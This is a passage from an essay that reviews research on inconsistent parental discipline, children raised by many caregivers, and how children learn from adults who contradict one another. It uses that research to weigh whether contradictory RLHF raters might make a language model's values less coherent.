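More importantly, the measure missed the standard example of such inconsistency, which is threatening a punishment and not carrying it out. The list for older children included this behavior, but the researchers classed it as negative attention, so a parent who did nothing else counted as fully consistent within that episode. Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that what matters within an episode may be whether the parent finally gives in, rather than how many kinds of reaction came first. This could explain why Gardner found a link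 and they did not.

After controlling for the kinds of reaction mothers used, consistency remained important for toddlers, while the kinds of reaction hardly mattered. For older children, the same control almost eliminated the link with consistency. Parents who used more punishment and negative attention had more disruptive children, and parents who were consistent across episodes used less of both. Negative attention included the empty threats, though, so this control may also have removed part of the effect of inconsistency.

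The children's age could explain why the samples differed. By the time children reach early school age, some families may have settled into consistent mutual hostility. But the two samples also differed in how disruptive the children were and how the researchers measured it, so the study can't show that age was the reason.

The index has another problem, which could produce a link even if all parents were equally consistent. A mother who picked one of the five kinds of reaction at random for each tantrum would score about 0.05 on average over 20 tantrums but 0.5 over two, because a short diary leaves little room for variety. The toddlers had between two and 20 tantrums. If the severity score adds up hits, kicks and similar acts over the week, toddlers with more tantrums would tend to have higher severity scores and mothers who looked less consistent. The reported analyses didn't control for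 the number of tantrums. A milder version could affect the older sample, because parents recorded reactions only on days when their child had been disruptive.

### One year later

A year after the diaries, 86 of the toddlers' mothers completed a questionnaire about their child's aggression and attention problems. Before the diary week, most had estimated how often they had reacted to tantrums in each way over the previous month. The researchers applied the same index to these estimates to measure general consistency. Like the Alabama questionnaire, this measure mixes the two kinds, but it doesn't rely on parents' judgments of how consistent they are.

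Mothers with higher general consistency reported fewer problems a year later (β = −0.31), even after controlling for tantrum severity during the diary week. The diary measures added nothing to this prediction. Consistency across episodes had a modest correlation with later problems on its own (−0.22), but not after the controls.

This result is surprising because a diary should be more accurate than a mother's memory of a whole month. But the average toddler had only about six tantrums during the week, which may be too few to show how a mother usually behaves. Her general estimate draws on a longer period. It also came from a questionnaire, as did her report on her child a year later, so the way she answers questionnaires could have influenced both. A mother who ticks "sometimes" for everything would look inconsistent on the first questionnaire and might report every problem to some degree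 on the second.

### Who causes what

Difficult children may also make their parents inconsistent, which would explain most of these results. A mother whose son has one mild tantrum may only need to comfort him. If he bites someone every afternoon, she may comfort him, then try a time-out, then try ignoring him, because nothing has worked. Van den Akker and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. This effect could also explain why the diary measures tracked behaviour during the same week but didn't help predict it a year later.

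A longer study in New Zealand, *Strict and inconsistent discipline in childhood* (1991), used mothers' reports from when their children were seven and nine. Inconsistent discipline was associated with early behaviour problems, but strict discipline was not. This makes it less likely that "inconsistent" was just another word for "harsh", but it doesn't show whether the discipline or the behaviour came first.

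In *Associations of Parenting Dimensions and Styles with Externalizing Problems of Children and Adolescents*, a meta-analysis of 1,435 studies, Pinquart (2017) found that parenting and children's problem behaviour each predicted later changes in the other. The associations were mostly small. Pinquart examined broad features of parenting such as warmth and harsh control, so the results don't give an effect size for inconsistency itself.

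Shared genes are another possible explanation. An impulsive father may find it hard to carry out the punishments he threatens, and his daughter may inherit some of his impulsiveness and hit other children. The two habits would then occur together even if his empty threats had no effect on her. Controlling for the child's age and the parents' education, as Van den Akker and colleagues did, doesn't account for shared genes. A study of adoptive families would help, because adoptive parents usually don't share the relevant genes with the child. A parent's depression or money troubles could also disrupt both the parent's discipline and the child's behaviour.

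Experiments avoid most of these difficulties because the researcher, not the child, decides how the adult will behave. They provide the best evidence that some kinds of inconsistency can worsen behaviour. But they last only minutes, and the worry about upbringing is about the effects of inconsistent discipline over years.

### What parent training can show

Trials of parent training cover longer periods. These programmes teach parents better ways to handle misbehaviour and often try to improve their relationship with the child. *Meta-meta-analysis on the effectiveness of parent-based interventions* (Mingebach, Kamp-Becker and colleagues, 2018) pooled 26 earlier meta-analyses and corrected for the many trials that appeared in more than one. Training reduced externalizing problems by 0.45 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average child whose parents had training was better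 behaved than about 67% of children whose parents had not.

The effect on children's behaviour overall was 0.62 when the data came from observers and 0.51 when they came from parents. Wishful reporting by parents, who may want to believe that a course they spent weeks on worked, is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so they don't show that parents understated the benefits.

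Mingebach and colleagues also found that the improvements lasted. This finding is less certain because some of the follow-up figures compare children's behaviour with their own earlier behaviour rather than with that of an untrained group, and children may improve as they grow up. The results also varied considerably between meta-analyses.

The trials are good evidence that changing how parents behave can change how children behave, which counts against the view that difficult children or shared genes explain everything. But they are much weaker evidence about consistency, because a parent who learns to follow through on warnings may also learn to praise more, shout less and give clearer instructions. Training can also improve parents' mental health. Any of these changes could account for some of the 0.45. To isolate consistency, a trial would have to teach two groups of parents the same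 skills and train only one group to apply them every time.

### Badly behaved or confused?

Premise 2 in the argument about raters was that contradictory feedback makes children's values less coherent. Nearly all the studies described here measured something else. Acker and O'Leary looked at toddlers' demands and distress, Deur and Parke counted punches, and Van den Akker and colleagues measured tantrums and disruptive behaviour. The questionnaire that mothers in the last of these studies completed a year later includes the statement "My child does not seem to feel guilty after misbehavior", which is closer to conscience, but the researchers combined it with 23 other items into a single score.

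To test coherence directly, researchers could, for example, tell children the same story about a stolen toy in two wordings and see whether each child judged the thief the same way both times. They could then compare children whose parents disciplined them consistently with children whose parents did not.

The reward explanation gives little reason to expect muddled values. A girl who screams in the supermarket because screaming sometimes gets her sweets has a clear and stable goal, and she has learned something true about her parents. She keeps screaming after they stop giving in because it worked before, not because she wants contradictory things. If unpredictability does harm through stress, she might find it harder to act on her values when she is angry. Her actions wouldn't match her preferences, which is incoherent in one sense, but that wouldn't mean she held contradictory views about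 right and wrong.

*Outcome expectations and inconsistent discipline*, a University of Alabama thesis, set out to study how inconsistent discipline and children's beliefs about whether aggression works affect each other. Such beliefs are a little closer to values, but a child can steadily believe both that hitting works and that it is wrong.

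## Children raised by many caregivers

A parent who punishes on Monday and laughs on Tuesday is one person being inconsistent. A pool of raters has more in common with the group of people who look after a child in a village or an orphanage. Some childhoods of that kind go well and others go very badly, partly because "many caregivers" can mean four different things:

- number: how many people look after the child
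- turnover: how often familiar caregivers leave and new ones replace them
- contradiction: how far caregivers demand different things, or respond differently to the same behaviour
- responsiveness: how quickly and suitably caregivers answer the child's needs

The number of caregivers, their turnover, their agreement on rules, and their responsiveness don't always go together. A boy whose ten aunts all live nearby has many caregivers but little turnover, while a girl with a new nanny every three months has one caregiver at a time but high turnover. Two grandmothers may disagree about sweets for years, yet both respond quickly whenever the child cries. A nurse with twelve babies on her ward may be there every day and apply the same rules to all of them, but still leave most of them crying.

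### Infants in hunter-gatherer camps

Anthropologists call anyone other than the mother who cares for a child an allomother. Bridgers and Fox (2024), in *Lonely, stressed-out moms*, review evidence that allomothers play a critical part in all of today's hunter-gatherer societies. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, they hold babies 85% of the time in the first days after birth. Over the first year, Hadza mothers are involved with their babies in 78% of daytime minutes, fathers and older sisters in about 18% each, and grandmothers and older brothers in about 9% each. (Several people can be involved at once.) The Aka of central Africa pass young infants from one person to another about seven times an hour in camp.

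Kruger and Konner (2010), in *Who responds to crying*, found that the !Kung of southern Africa only partly fit their common description as a people whose mothers do nearly everything. !Kung mothers responded to every bout of crying that lasted 30 seconds or more, but other people joined them half the time. Someone else responded without the mother to a third of all bouts. Those bouts must have lasted under 30 seconds, and some may have stayed short because somebody else was close by.

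The BaYaka, who live in the forests of the Republic of the Congo, share child care more widely. The anthropologist Nikhil Chaudhary followed 18 children aged four or under and recorded their interactions with caregivers every 30 seconds. A colleague of his writes in the magazine Sapiens that allomothers (caregivers other than the mother) gave about 40% of the close care, and that mothers responded to just under half of the bouts of crying. According to ScienceAlert's *Children May Be Evolutionarily Primed to Need More Than 2 Parents*, children usually had around 10 caregivers a day, sometimes more than 20, and someone usually responded to a cry within 25 seconds. Caregivers almost always responded with comfort and never scolded the child. Just a few people, though, provided most of the care that each child received from allomothers.

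For *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024) used wearable sensors to record who spent time near young children among the BaYaka and the Agta of the Philippines. Siblings, other young people and unrelated campmates were the most involved in both populations. Fathers' and grandmothers' involvement varied most between the two. However, a sensor can't distinguish someone minding a toddler from someone just sitting nearby.

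Differences between peoples may also be smaller than their reputations suggest. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the !Xun of Namibia, known for close contact between mother and child, with the Baka of Cameroon, known for shared care. Observers followed 17 !Xun and 23 Baka children under five for about 500 hours in total, recording both groups in 30-second intervals. Mothers held their children in 16% of intervals among the !Xun and 17% among the Baka. Other people held them in 9% of intervals among the !Xun and 15% among the Baka.

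Those averages include four-year-olds, whom hardly anyone carries. Among children younger than 30 months, !Xun mothers held their children 27% of the time and Baka mothers 28%, while other people held them 15% and 24% of the time. If two people rarely held a child within the same half-minute, people other than the mother did about 36% of the holding of younger !Xun children and 46% of the holding of younger Baka children. Baka children therefore got more holding from other people, but no less from their mothers. The comparison covers only one village of each people, observed 19 years apart.

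Children in these societies have many caregivers, and the best evidence on crying, from the !Kung and BaYaka, suggests that those caregivers are very responsive. Sharing the care may help them to be so. Kruger and Konner suggest that support from others makes it easier for !Kung mothers to respond so reliably, and Bridgers and Fox argue that mothers in industrial societies suffer more depression partly because they lack such help.

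Caregiver turnover is harder to judge. Agta families often move between camps, so some of the people around a child change, but her parents and siblings presumably move with her. None of these studies measured how often caregivers contradict each other. Caregivers who all comfort a crying baby could still disagree about whether to let a four-year-old play with a knife.

These observations also don't show how the children turned out. Tarsha and Narvaez (2023), in *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development*, argue that having several responsive caregivers besides the mother, along with breastfeeding, touch and free play, helps make children prosocial, meaning inclined to care about others. Part of their evidence is that nomadic foragers tend to be generous and egalitarian. But foragers differ from other people in many ways besides childcare, and people can be generous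 without having coherent values.

### Nights in the kibbutz

Israel's kibbutzim, which are cooperative communities, provide something closer to a test. Their founders wanted to free women for other work and to prepare children for communal life. Children therefore spent their days in a children's house with professional caregivers, and saw their parents mainly in the late afternoon and evening. According to *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), kibbutz educators also thought that two emotional centres, the parents' home and the children's house, would protect children from their parents' shortcomings. This resembles the hope that a pool of raters will offset any one rater's mistakes.

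In many kibbutzim, children also slept in the children's house. This was extremely unusual; in a worldwide sample of 183 societies, researchers found none in which infants slept away from their parents. By the early 1990s, only three of Israel's 260 kibbutzim still had children sleep there.

Psychologists studied how having many caregivers affects attachment, the bond that leads an infant to seek comfort from a particular person. Their standard test is the Strange Situation, in which a mother twice leaves her infant for three minutes and observers watch what the infant does when she returns. A securely attached infant may be upset but soon calms down. An avoidant infant keeps away from her. An ambivalent infant both seeks and resists contact.

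In a 1985 study that Aviezer and colleagues review, 59% of 85 kibbutz infants who slept communally were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 75% of 36 infants in city day care and 65–70% of infants in most studies. The city infants also spent their days in group care, so the researchers suspected that communal sleeping explained the kibbutz infants' lower rate.

In *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (1994), Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 from kibbutzim where infants slept at home. Of the infants who slept communally, 48% were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of those who slept at home. All the insecure infants were ambivalent except one, who didn't fit any category. With so few infants, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 6 to 58 percentage points. When the researchers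 added a category for infants with no clear strategy for coping with the separation, the secure shares fell to 26% and 60%, but the gap remained large.

Each kibbutz chose between the two arrangements for all its members, largely for ideological reasons, so families were not assigned at random. Sagi and colleagues therefore checked whether the groups differed in other ways. They found that daytime care was of similar quality, the infants had similar temperaments, and the mothers were similarly anxious about leaving them. Mothers and infants also played together in much the same way. Mothers whose infants slept at home had spent more periods away from them (1.3 on average, compared with 0.5), but this didn't explain the difference in attachment. Aviezer and colleagues add that parents and caregivers were more permissive where children slept at home, and researchers have not separated the effect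 of this from that of where the children slept.

Criticism of communal sleeping in the kibbutz is mainly about who looked after the children at night. Two watchwomen were responsible for every child under the age of 12, and they monitored the children's houses by intercom and by making rounds. A different pair took over each week. Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1997) explain in *Ecological Constraints for Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment* that about 50 women shared the duty, each serving for a week about every six months. A woman who had learned how to settle an infant would therefore not be on duty again until he was about six months older.

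A kibbutz had about 8 to 15 births a year, so if families stayed, two women would have had roughly 100 to 180 children to watch. Infants in the communal group cried about ten times a week on average, and the person who came was often unfamiliar and slow to arrive.

Communal nights therefore combined high turnover with poor responsiveness, and the comparison can't show which caused the harm. They also separated infants from their mothers. Sagi and colleagues think that infants experienced the mother as inconsistently responsive, because she comforted them by day but was absent when they woke at night. Her absence followed a regular schedule, so if the researchers are right, a pattern that an adult would find predictable may not help a one-year-old.

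The 1997 study used most of the same families, so it doesn't independently confirm the result, but it shows that the mothers were probably not the cause. The researchers interviewed mothers about their own childhoods and classified them as secure if they could discuss their early relationships openly, whether the memories were good or bad. The share of secure mothers was similar where infants slept communally (65%) and where they slept at home (72%). But 16 of the 18 secure mothers whose infants slept at home had securely attached infants, compared with 6 of the 13 whose infants slept communally.

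From their second year, the infants who slept at home also spent about nine hours a day, six days a week, with caregivers. A 1969 survey of the whole kibbutz movement found that between a quarter and a third of caregivers left each year, though fewer left the infant groups than the toddler groups. Yet 80% of the infants who slept at home were securely attached to their mothers, which is above the usual range. Having several caregivers, with some turnover among them, evidently doesn't prevent a close bond with a parent.

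Kibbutz infants also formed separate attachments to different people. In the 1985 study, 67% were securely attached to their fathers and 53% to a professional caregiver, and an infant's attachment to one adult didn't predict its attachment to another. When researchers assessed most of these children again at age five, those who had been securely attached to their caregiver were more empathic and independent in kindergarten. Attachment to parents had no significant link with these qualities. Aviezer and colleagues suggest this is because the children had formed their relationships with caregivers in a setting similar to kindergarten, among other children.

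Insecure attachment in infancy didn't obviously lead to bad behaviour later. Aviezer and colleagues cite a 1984 research summary that found children from the two sleeping arrangements were very similar in behaviour disorders, social adjustment and self-image. Kibbutz children generally became well-functioning adults, although some studies found less emotional intensity in their close relationships.

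### Orphanages with rotating staff

Orphanages often combine high caregiver turnover with neglect throughout the day. The University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute's *The Effects of Early Social-Emotional Experience* describes a typical institution for young children as having many, changing caregivers who provide physical care but almost no sensitive interaction. Children in such places tend to develop badly, but turnover and neglect occur together so regularly that observation alone can hardly separate their effects.

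The strongest evidence that institutional care itself does harm comes from the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomized trial in Romania that began in 2001. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide which half would stay in institutional care and which half would go to foster families the researchers had found and trained. The institutions had about 12 children for each caregiver, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*.

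*Placement in Foster Care Enhances Quality of Attachment Among Young Institutionalized Children* (Smyke, Zeanah and colleagues, 2010) found that foster care had improved the children's attachments at 42 months of age. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the fostered group was also less irritable in adolescence. The researchers assigned children to foster or institutional care at random, which rules out the explanation that healthier children were more likely to get a family. The trial may understate the benefit, because some of the children assigned to institutional care later moved to families.

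But foster care changed several things at once. Children moved from the care of rotating staff to a single household, where they also got a much larger share of a caregiver's attention. The trial shows that these changes helped overall, but not how much of the benefit came from having the same caregivers every day.

Comparing children who all lived in institutions gives a better idea of what responsiveness contributes. Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues (2005), in *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, studied 95 institutionalized children and 50 who lived with their families. Among the institutionalized children, those who received better care had better-formed attachments, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive level and other factors. Institutional life alone can't explain this difference, because all 95 children lived in institutions. However, the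 result is only a correlation, and attachment may also affect care, since staff may be warmer towards a child who smiles at them.

Researchers in St Petersburg tried improving orphanages rather than replacing them. *The Effects of Early Social-Emotional and Relationship Experience* compares children who had many caregivers, who did routine work with minimal interaction, with children who had fewer caregivers, who were trained to be warm and responsive while doing the same work. The second kind of care substantially improved children's development. *Improving care quality and preventing maltreatment in institutional care* cites a follow-up that found benefits up to six years later. The children who did better had both fewer caregivers and more responsive ones, so it is unclear which mattered more.

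The review *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* concludes that training caregivers can improve children's emotional, physical and intellectual development. This is some evidence that responsiveness matters, since training can change how a caregiver treats a child without changing who the caregiver is. But some of the programmes reviewed also reduced the number of caregivers per group or gave each child more consistent care from one main person.

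### Adults who disagree

These cases provide little evidence about contradiction, the dimension that matters most for raters. Families in which the parents disagree about how to raise their child provide more direct evidence. A 2010 meta-analysis by Teubert and Pinquart found a small association between parents' conflict over child-rearing and poorer adjustment in their children.

Even this link has more to do with conflict between parents than with contradictory rules. If a mother allows television at breakfast, a father forbids it, and neither minds what the other does, their son gets contradictory rules without any conflict. Another couple may agree on every rule but quarrel bitterly about who failed to enforce it. If their daughter becomes anxious or aggressive, the quarrels are a more likely cause than the rules. A child's difficult behavior can also make parents argue more.

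The kibbutz is a more peaceful example of adults who wanted different things. Observers described parents as emotional and eager to meet their children's needs, and caregivers as more businesslike. Caregivers did much of the work of teaching children table manners and sharing, and mothers thought caregivers demanded more. Children who slept at home lived with this difference every day, and most were securely attached to their mothers.

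The experience of children raised by many caregivers is mildly reassuring, but caregivers who divide up the work aren't necessarily contradicting each other. For example, a caregiver who teaches a girl to share her toys doesn't contradict a father who cuddles her. To test the effects of contradiction properly, researchers would need to study children whose caregivers were equally familiar and responsive but enforced opposite rules.

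### Where a pool of raters fits

The table compares the main cases with a pool of raters.

| | Number | Turnover | Contradiction | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaYaka infants | About 10 a day | Some, as families move | Not measured | Very high |
| Kibbutz infants sleeping at home | Parents and a few caregivers | Moderate | Different roles | High |
| Kibbutz infants sleeping communally | The same, plus about 50 watchwomen | New watchwomen every week | Different roles | High by day, poor at night |
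| Orphanage infants | Many | High | Not measured | Very low |
| Raters | About 40 to several thousand | Varies by project | High | No clear equivalent |

Having many caregivers seems harmless in itself, since infants in a BaYaka camp and in an orphanage both have many but receive very different care. The clearest harm appears where high turnover and poor responsiveness occur together. There is more separate evidence for the effect of responsiveness than for that of turnover. It comes from differences among children in Romanian institutions and, less clearly, from programmes that trained staff. Turnover may do harm mostly by making care less responsive, because a stranger doesn't know what a particular child's cry means.

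On this evidence, the large size of a rater pool is no reason to worry. A few people provide most of a BaYaka child's care, and a few raters may likewise provide most of the labels, as they did for WebGPT.

When a caregiver leaves, an infant loses someone she recognises and may have learned to go to for comfort. Rater turnover has no equivalent effect on a standard reward model, which receives no information about who supplied each label. New raters may have different preferences from the old ones, but the resulting contradictions in the labels would be the same if both groups had worked at the same time.

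Responsiveness is the hardest dimension to apply to RLHF. Psychologists use the term to mean noticing what a child needs and providing it, and nothing in RLHF corresponds to picking up a crying baby. The harm that neglect does to infants is therefore a poor guide to what RLHF does to a model.

Raters often contradict one another, but the evidence from children is weakest on the effects of contradiction. The worst outcomes in kibbutzim and orphanages had other plausible causes, and they don't support the premise that contradictory feedback makes children's values less coherent.

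Attachment and adjustment are also different outcomes from consistency. Attachment describes how a child uses a particular person for comfort, and adjustment mostly describes how well the child copes and behaves. The ambivalent infants come closest to incoherence, since they reach for their mother and push her away within a few minutes. But this is how they treat one person under stress, and the same infant may settle easily with his father. Researchers would have to test him years later to find out whether he treated like cases alike.

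## How children learn values from people who contradict one another

Suppose a boy's mother laughs when he swears and his grandmother sends him to his room. If he still grows up with a settled view of swearing, he may have trusted one of them more than the other. He may have picked up one rule and applied it more regularly than the adults around him did. Or he may have worked out what each of them cared about, then decided whether he agreed. Psychologists have evidence on all three possibilities, although much of it concerns how children learn words rather than morals.

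### Children notice who is speaking

In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds films of two women naming familiar objects. One woman might call a spoon a spoon while the other called it a duck. The women then gave conflicting made-up names to things the children didn't recognise, such as a sprinkler attachment, and the experimenter asked which name was right. The table shows how often children chose the name given by the woman who had been right more often. Children who guessed would choose it 50% of the time.

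| Familiar objects each woman named correctly | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

When both women had made a mistake, three-year-olds only guessed, and some complained that neither was very good. Pasquini and colleagues infer that three-year-olds distrust anyone who has made an error, whereas four-year-olds keep track of how often each person errs. In a second experiment, four-year-olds also believed a woman who had been right 75% of the time over one who had been right 25% of the time, so they weren't just separating people who are always right from people who are always wrong.

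Four-year-olds were clearly better at this than three-year-olds, but it is less certain that the two ages use different strategies. The first experiment had only about 20 children of each age, and the effect of the women's records didn't differ significantly between the ages. In *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, three-year-olds preferred a neutral person to an inaccurate one but didn't prefer an accurate person to a neutral one, which gives some support to the idea that the strategies differ.

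Young children's tendency to trust some people over others is well established. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, which pools 51 studies of children aged three to six, reports medium-to-large preferences for knowledgeable people and for people with positive social characteristics. In *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), children aged three, four and five all initially favoured a familiar teacher over an unfamiliar one when the two contradicted each other. That preference can reverse if the familiar teacher proves less accurate.

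Children can't check whether swearing is wrong the way they can check whether something is a spoon, so noticing which adults agree may be more useful for moral questions. In *Going With the Flow*, Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) showed children three unfamiliar objects and asked which was, for example, the "modi". In a film, three women pointed to one object and a fourth pointed to another. Three-year-olds sided with the majority 67% of the time and four-year-olds 70%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Two of the majority then left, and the remaining two women gave conflicting names to new objects. Children accepted the majority member's name about 60% of the time, so the dissenter had lost some credibility even on questions where nobody had outvoted her.

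Children may go along with a majority without believing it. Haun and Tomasello found in 2011 that young children conform less when they can answer in private. Children also don't always judge people by how accurate they have been. *Living in a digital ecology* reports an experiment in which 180 Chinese preschoolers, aged about four on average, learned words from a person, a robot or a voice assistant. They distrusted robots and voice assistants that had made mistakes, but generally trusted people, even inaccurate ones. Each child learned from only one source, so hearing a second person disagree may be what prompts children to compare how accurate people have been. If so, contradiction would help children learn whom to believe.

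### Making an inconsistent language regular

Simon was a deaf boy whose parents had learned American Sign Language in their late teens. Like many people who learn a language late, they made frequent grammatical mistakes, and he had no one else to learn it from. But in *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) found that his signing was more regular than theirs. He used certain required forms for motion about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for his parents. Chen and Schuler (2022) explain that he did this by using his parents' most common forms even more often than they did, a process linguists call regularization. If the parents' correct form is also their most common one, a child who does this will end up with better grammar than either parent.

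Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, tested whether other children do the same. They taught a miniature language called Sillyspeak to 15 children, aged six on average, and eight adults. Some learners heard a meaningless little word after every noun, and others heard it after 60% of nouns, at random. After six short lessons, the learners completed new sentences.

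Five of the seven children who had heard the word 60% of the time imposed a fixed rule. One always used the word and four never did, while the other two varied. Two of the four adults in the same condition also imposed a fixed rule, and with such small groups the difference could easily be chance. The contrast is stronger with an earlier experiment in the same paper, which taught adults a larger version of the language. Only four of the 27 adults who heard inconsistent usage followed a fixed rule. On average, the adults used the word about as often as they had heard it.

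It is unclear why the four children never used the word. Two of the eight children who had heard it after every noun never used it either, so some children may have failed to learn it. The researchers had also taught the nouns without the word. Counting those lessons, only 35% of the nouns the four children heard came with it, so leaving it out was the more common pattern.

Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, avoided this problem by using two words, "ka" and "po". One followed nouns 67% of the time and the other 33%, again unpredictably. Adults used the more common word 67% of the time, almost exactly as often as they had heard it. Five- and six-year-olds used it 86% of the time, and by the last day 11 of the 15 children used it every time or all but once. Older children behaved more like adults. Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024) note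 that adults regularize too, though perhaps less than children or in fewer circumstances.

Children dropped the less common word only when its use followed no pattern. In another version of the language, Austin and colleagues kept the same proportions but made the choice of word depend on the noun, so that some animals always took "ka" and others always took "po". Children learned this pattern and used the more common word 67% of the time.

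The pattern can also depend on who is speaking. In *Acquiring variation in an artificial language*, Samara, Smith and colleagues (2017) had a man and a woman use two such words in different proportions. Six-year-olds learned which word went with which speaker, even when each speaker only tended to use one of them. A child who can do this with grammar might also learn two clear rules from adults who disagree, such as that swearing is allowed with his mother and forbidden with his grandmother.

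### Why grammar may be a poor guide to morals

In grammar, almost any rule works if everyone follows it, so a child can safely adopt whatever the people around her say most often. The most common reaction to misbehaviour is a less reliable guide to values. If adults laugh at six in ten of a boy's swear words and object to the rest, and he learns morals the way children learned Sillyspeak, he will conclude that swearing is fine. That rule is coherent, but it might not be the one his family hoped for. His sister might settle on the opposite rule, since children who heard the same Sillyspeak sentences didn't all regularize them in the same way.

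A child also has no reason to prefer "ka" to "po", whereas a rule that lets her keep another child's toy benefits her, and she may adopt it even if most adults object.

Language learners also get much more practice. Each Sillyspeak learner heard more than 200 nouns in sentences over six lessons, and few children hear people judge stealing that many times. The researchers also gave learners sentences to copy rather than rewarding or punishing what they said, which is closer to a language model's pretraining than to tuning on preference labels.

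Finally, someone who has learned a grammatical rule normally uses it, whereas a teenager may know exactly what his parents think of lying and lie anyway.

### Knowing parents' values and accepting them

A child can hold different values from her parents because she misunderstands theirs or because she understands them and disagrees. *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values* (Knafo and Schwartz, 2003) examined the first possibility in 547 Israeli adolescents aged 16 to 18. The adolescents reported which values they thought their parents wanted them to hold, and the researchers compared these reports with the parents' own answers. Adolescents were more accurate when their parents agreed with each other and when they saw their parents as warm and responsive.

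This is some of the most direct evidence on teachers of values who contradict one another, and it suggests that disagreement makes them harder to understand. But accuracy might rise with agreement for other reasons. A girl who confuses her mother's views with her father's will still be right if they agree. She could also do well by describing a typical Israeli parent if her own parents have typical values, and two such parents will tend to agree. Misunderstanding her parents also does not make her own values incoherent, since she may hold an orderly set of values that neither parent intended to teach.

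*Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents* (2012), which also reports on 547 adolescents, found that they were less likely to accept the values they attributed to their parents, and identified less with them, if they thought their parents' words and deeds didn't match. This suggests that parents' inconsistency affects acceptance, but the finding is a correlation, and adolescents who already reject their parents' values may be quicker to notice hypocrisy. Identifying with parents went with having similar values only among adolescents who perceived their mothers' values accurately. Those who identify with their mothers but misread them may adopt values their mothers don't hold.

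*Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence* (Knafo and Schwartz, 2004), a study of 267 adolescents, provides the clearest evidence that understanding parents' values is separate from accepting them. It sorted the adolescents by whether they had explored different identities and whether they had committed to one. Those who had explored, or were still exploring, perceived their parents' values more accurately, regardless of commitment. Those who had committed were more accepting of the values they perceived, even if they had never explored. Adolescents who commit early without exploring may therefore accept their parents' values while being somewhat wrong about what they are, and those still exploring may understand the values well without being convinced by them.

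Pressure can also lead teenagers to reject a rule they understand. According to a University of Rochester article on parenting research, teenagers who feel pressured or powerless may resist and rebel.

Standard RLHF has no equivalent of this choice. The tuning algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely, with no step that lets the language model accept or reject the standard behind the scores. The model may still fail to learn what the reward model scores highly, and it may behave differently in situations that its training didn't cover.

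### Do parents train their children?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks children learn by reinforcement, but that the rewards come from a system evolution built into the child's own brain. He sees parents and friends as part of the environment in which the child learns, and rejects the idea that parents train children the way developers train networks.

He illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Suppose developers trained a similar program entirely on games against people hired through MTurk. These people would affect how it played, because it would learn to exploit their weaknesses. But it wouldn't be imitating them or trying to do what they wanted, since its reward would come from winning. If they wanted it to play cautiously, they would have to wait for a cautious move and then lose on purpose. That would barely affect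 a program that was already certain to win, and it would be hard to judge how badly to play after a move that was only fairly cautious. This is much easier in RLHF, where a rater can just pick the more cautious response.

If Byrnes is right, parents who contradict each other don't give their child contradictory rewards. Similarly, if half of the Go players wanted cautious play and half wanted bold play, the program would still be rewarded only for winning. This would cast serious doubt on premise 3 of the argument about raters, that tuning resembles upbringing in the respects that matter. It would also undermine any attempt to reassure developers by pointing to children who turned out well despite contradictory parents, because those children's rewards would not have come directly from their parents.

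A child's brain may determine that sweets and attention feel good, but caregivers control many of these rewards. A father, for example, decides whether a tantrum gets them. Acker and O'Leary's telephone experiment suggests that caregivers can change what a child does by changing which acts they reward. If approval is rewarding, at least when it comes from someone the child loves, a parent's smile is quite similar to a rater's choice.

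The reply supports part of the comparison, but caregivers can't remove the pleasure a child gets from grabbing a toy or be sure how the child will take their reactions. A scolding may upset one child and please another who wanted attention. In RLHF, a higher score always counts in a response's favour. Raters therefore have more direct influence than parents over what gets rewarded, although each rater shares that influence with many others.

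### What a child can tell that a reward model can't

A child who receives contradictory instructions usually has other information that helps her make sense of them, whereas a standard reward model learns from a prompt, the responses and a record of which response the rater chose.

One thing missing from that record is the speaker's identity. Suppose a girl's mother is right about which berries are safe 90% of the time and her uncle is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the mother says a berry is safe and the uncle says it isn't, the chance that the mother is right is

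0.9 × 0.4/(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36/0.42,

or about 86%. If the girl heard the same two opinions without knowing whose they were, she would have no reason to favour either.

Adults often give reasons as well. If a father shouts "Don't run!" beside a swimming pool and "Run!" at a bus stop, his daughter can reconcile the two orders if he mentions the wet tiles and the approaching bus. She can also work out what to do on an icy pavement, where nobody has told her. A rater who rejects the sympathetic reply to the nervous speaker might have found it patronising or just too long. Even if the rater writes the reason down, the Bradley–Terry penalty uses only the choice.

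An adult's tone shows a child how seriously to take a reaction, and sometimes whether the adult means it. Corriveau and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Fusaro and Harris in which two people disagreed about the names of objects while bystanders smiled and nodded at one and frowned and shook their heads at the other. Four-year-olds preferred the names given by the person the bystanders approved of, and some kept trusting that person after the bystanders had left. Some preference datasets record how strongly a rater preferred a response, which captures a little of this information, but a rating of "slightly better" doesn't show whether the rater was amused, offended or bored.

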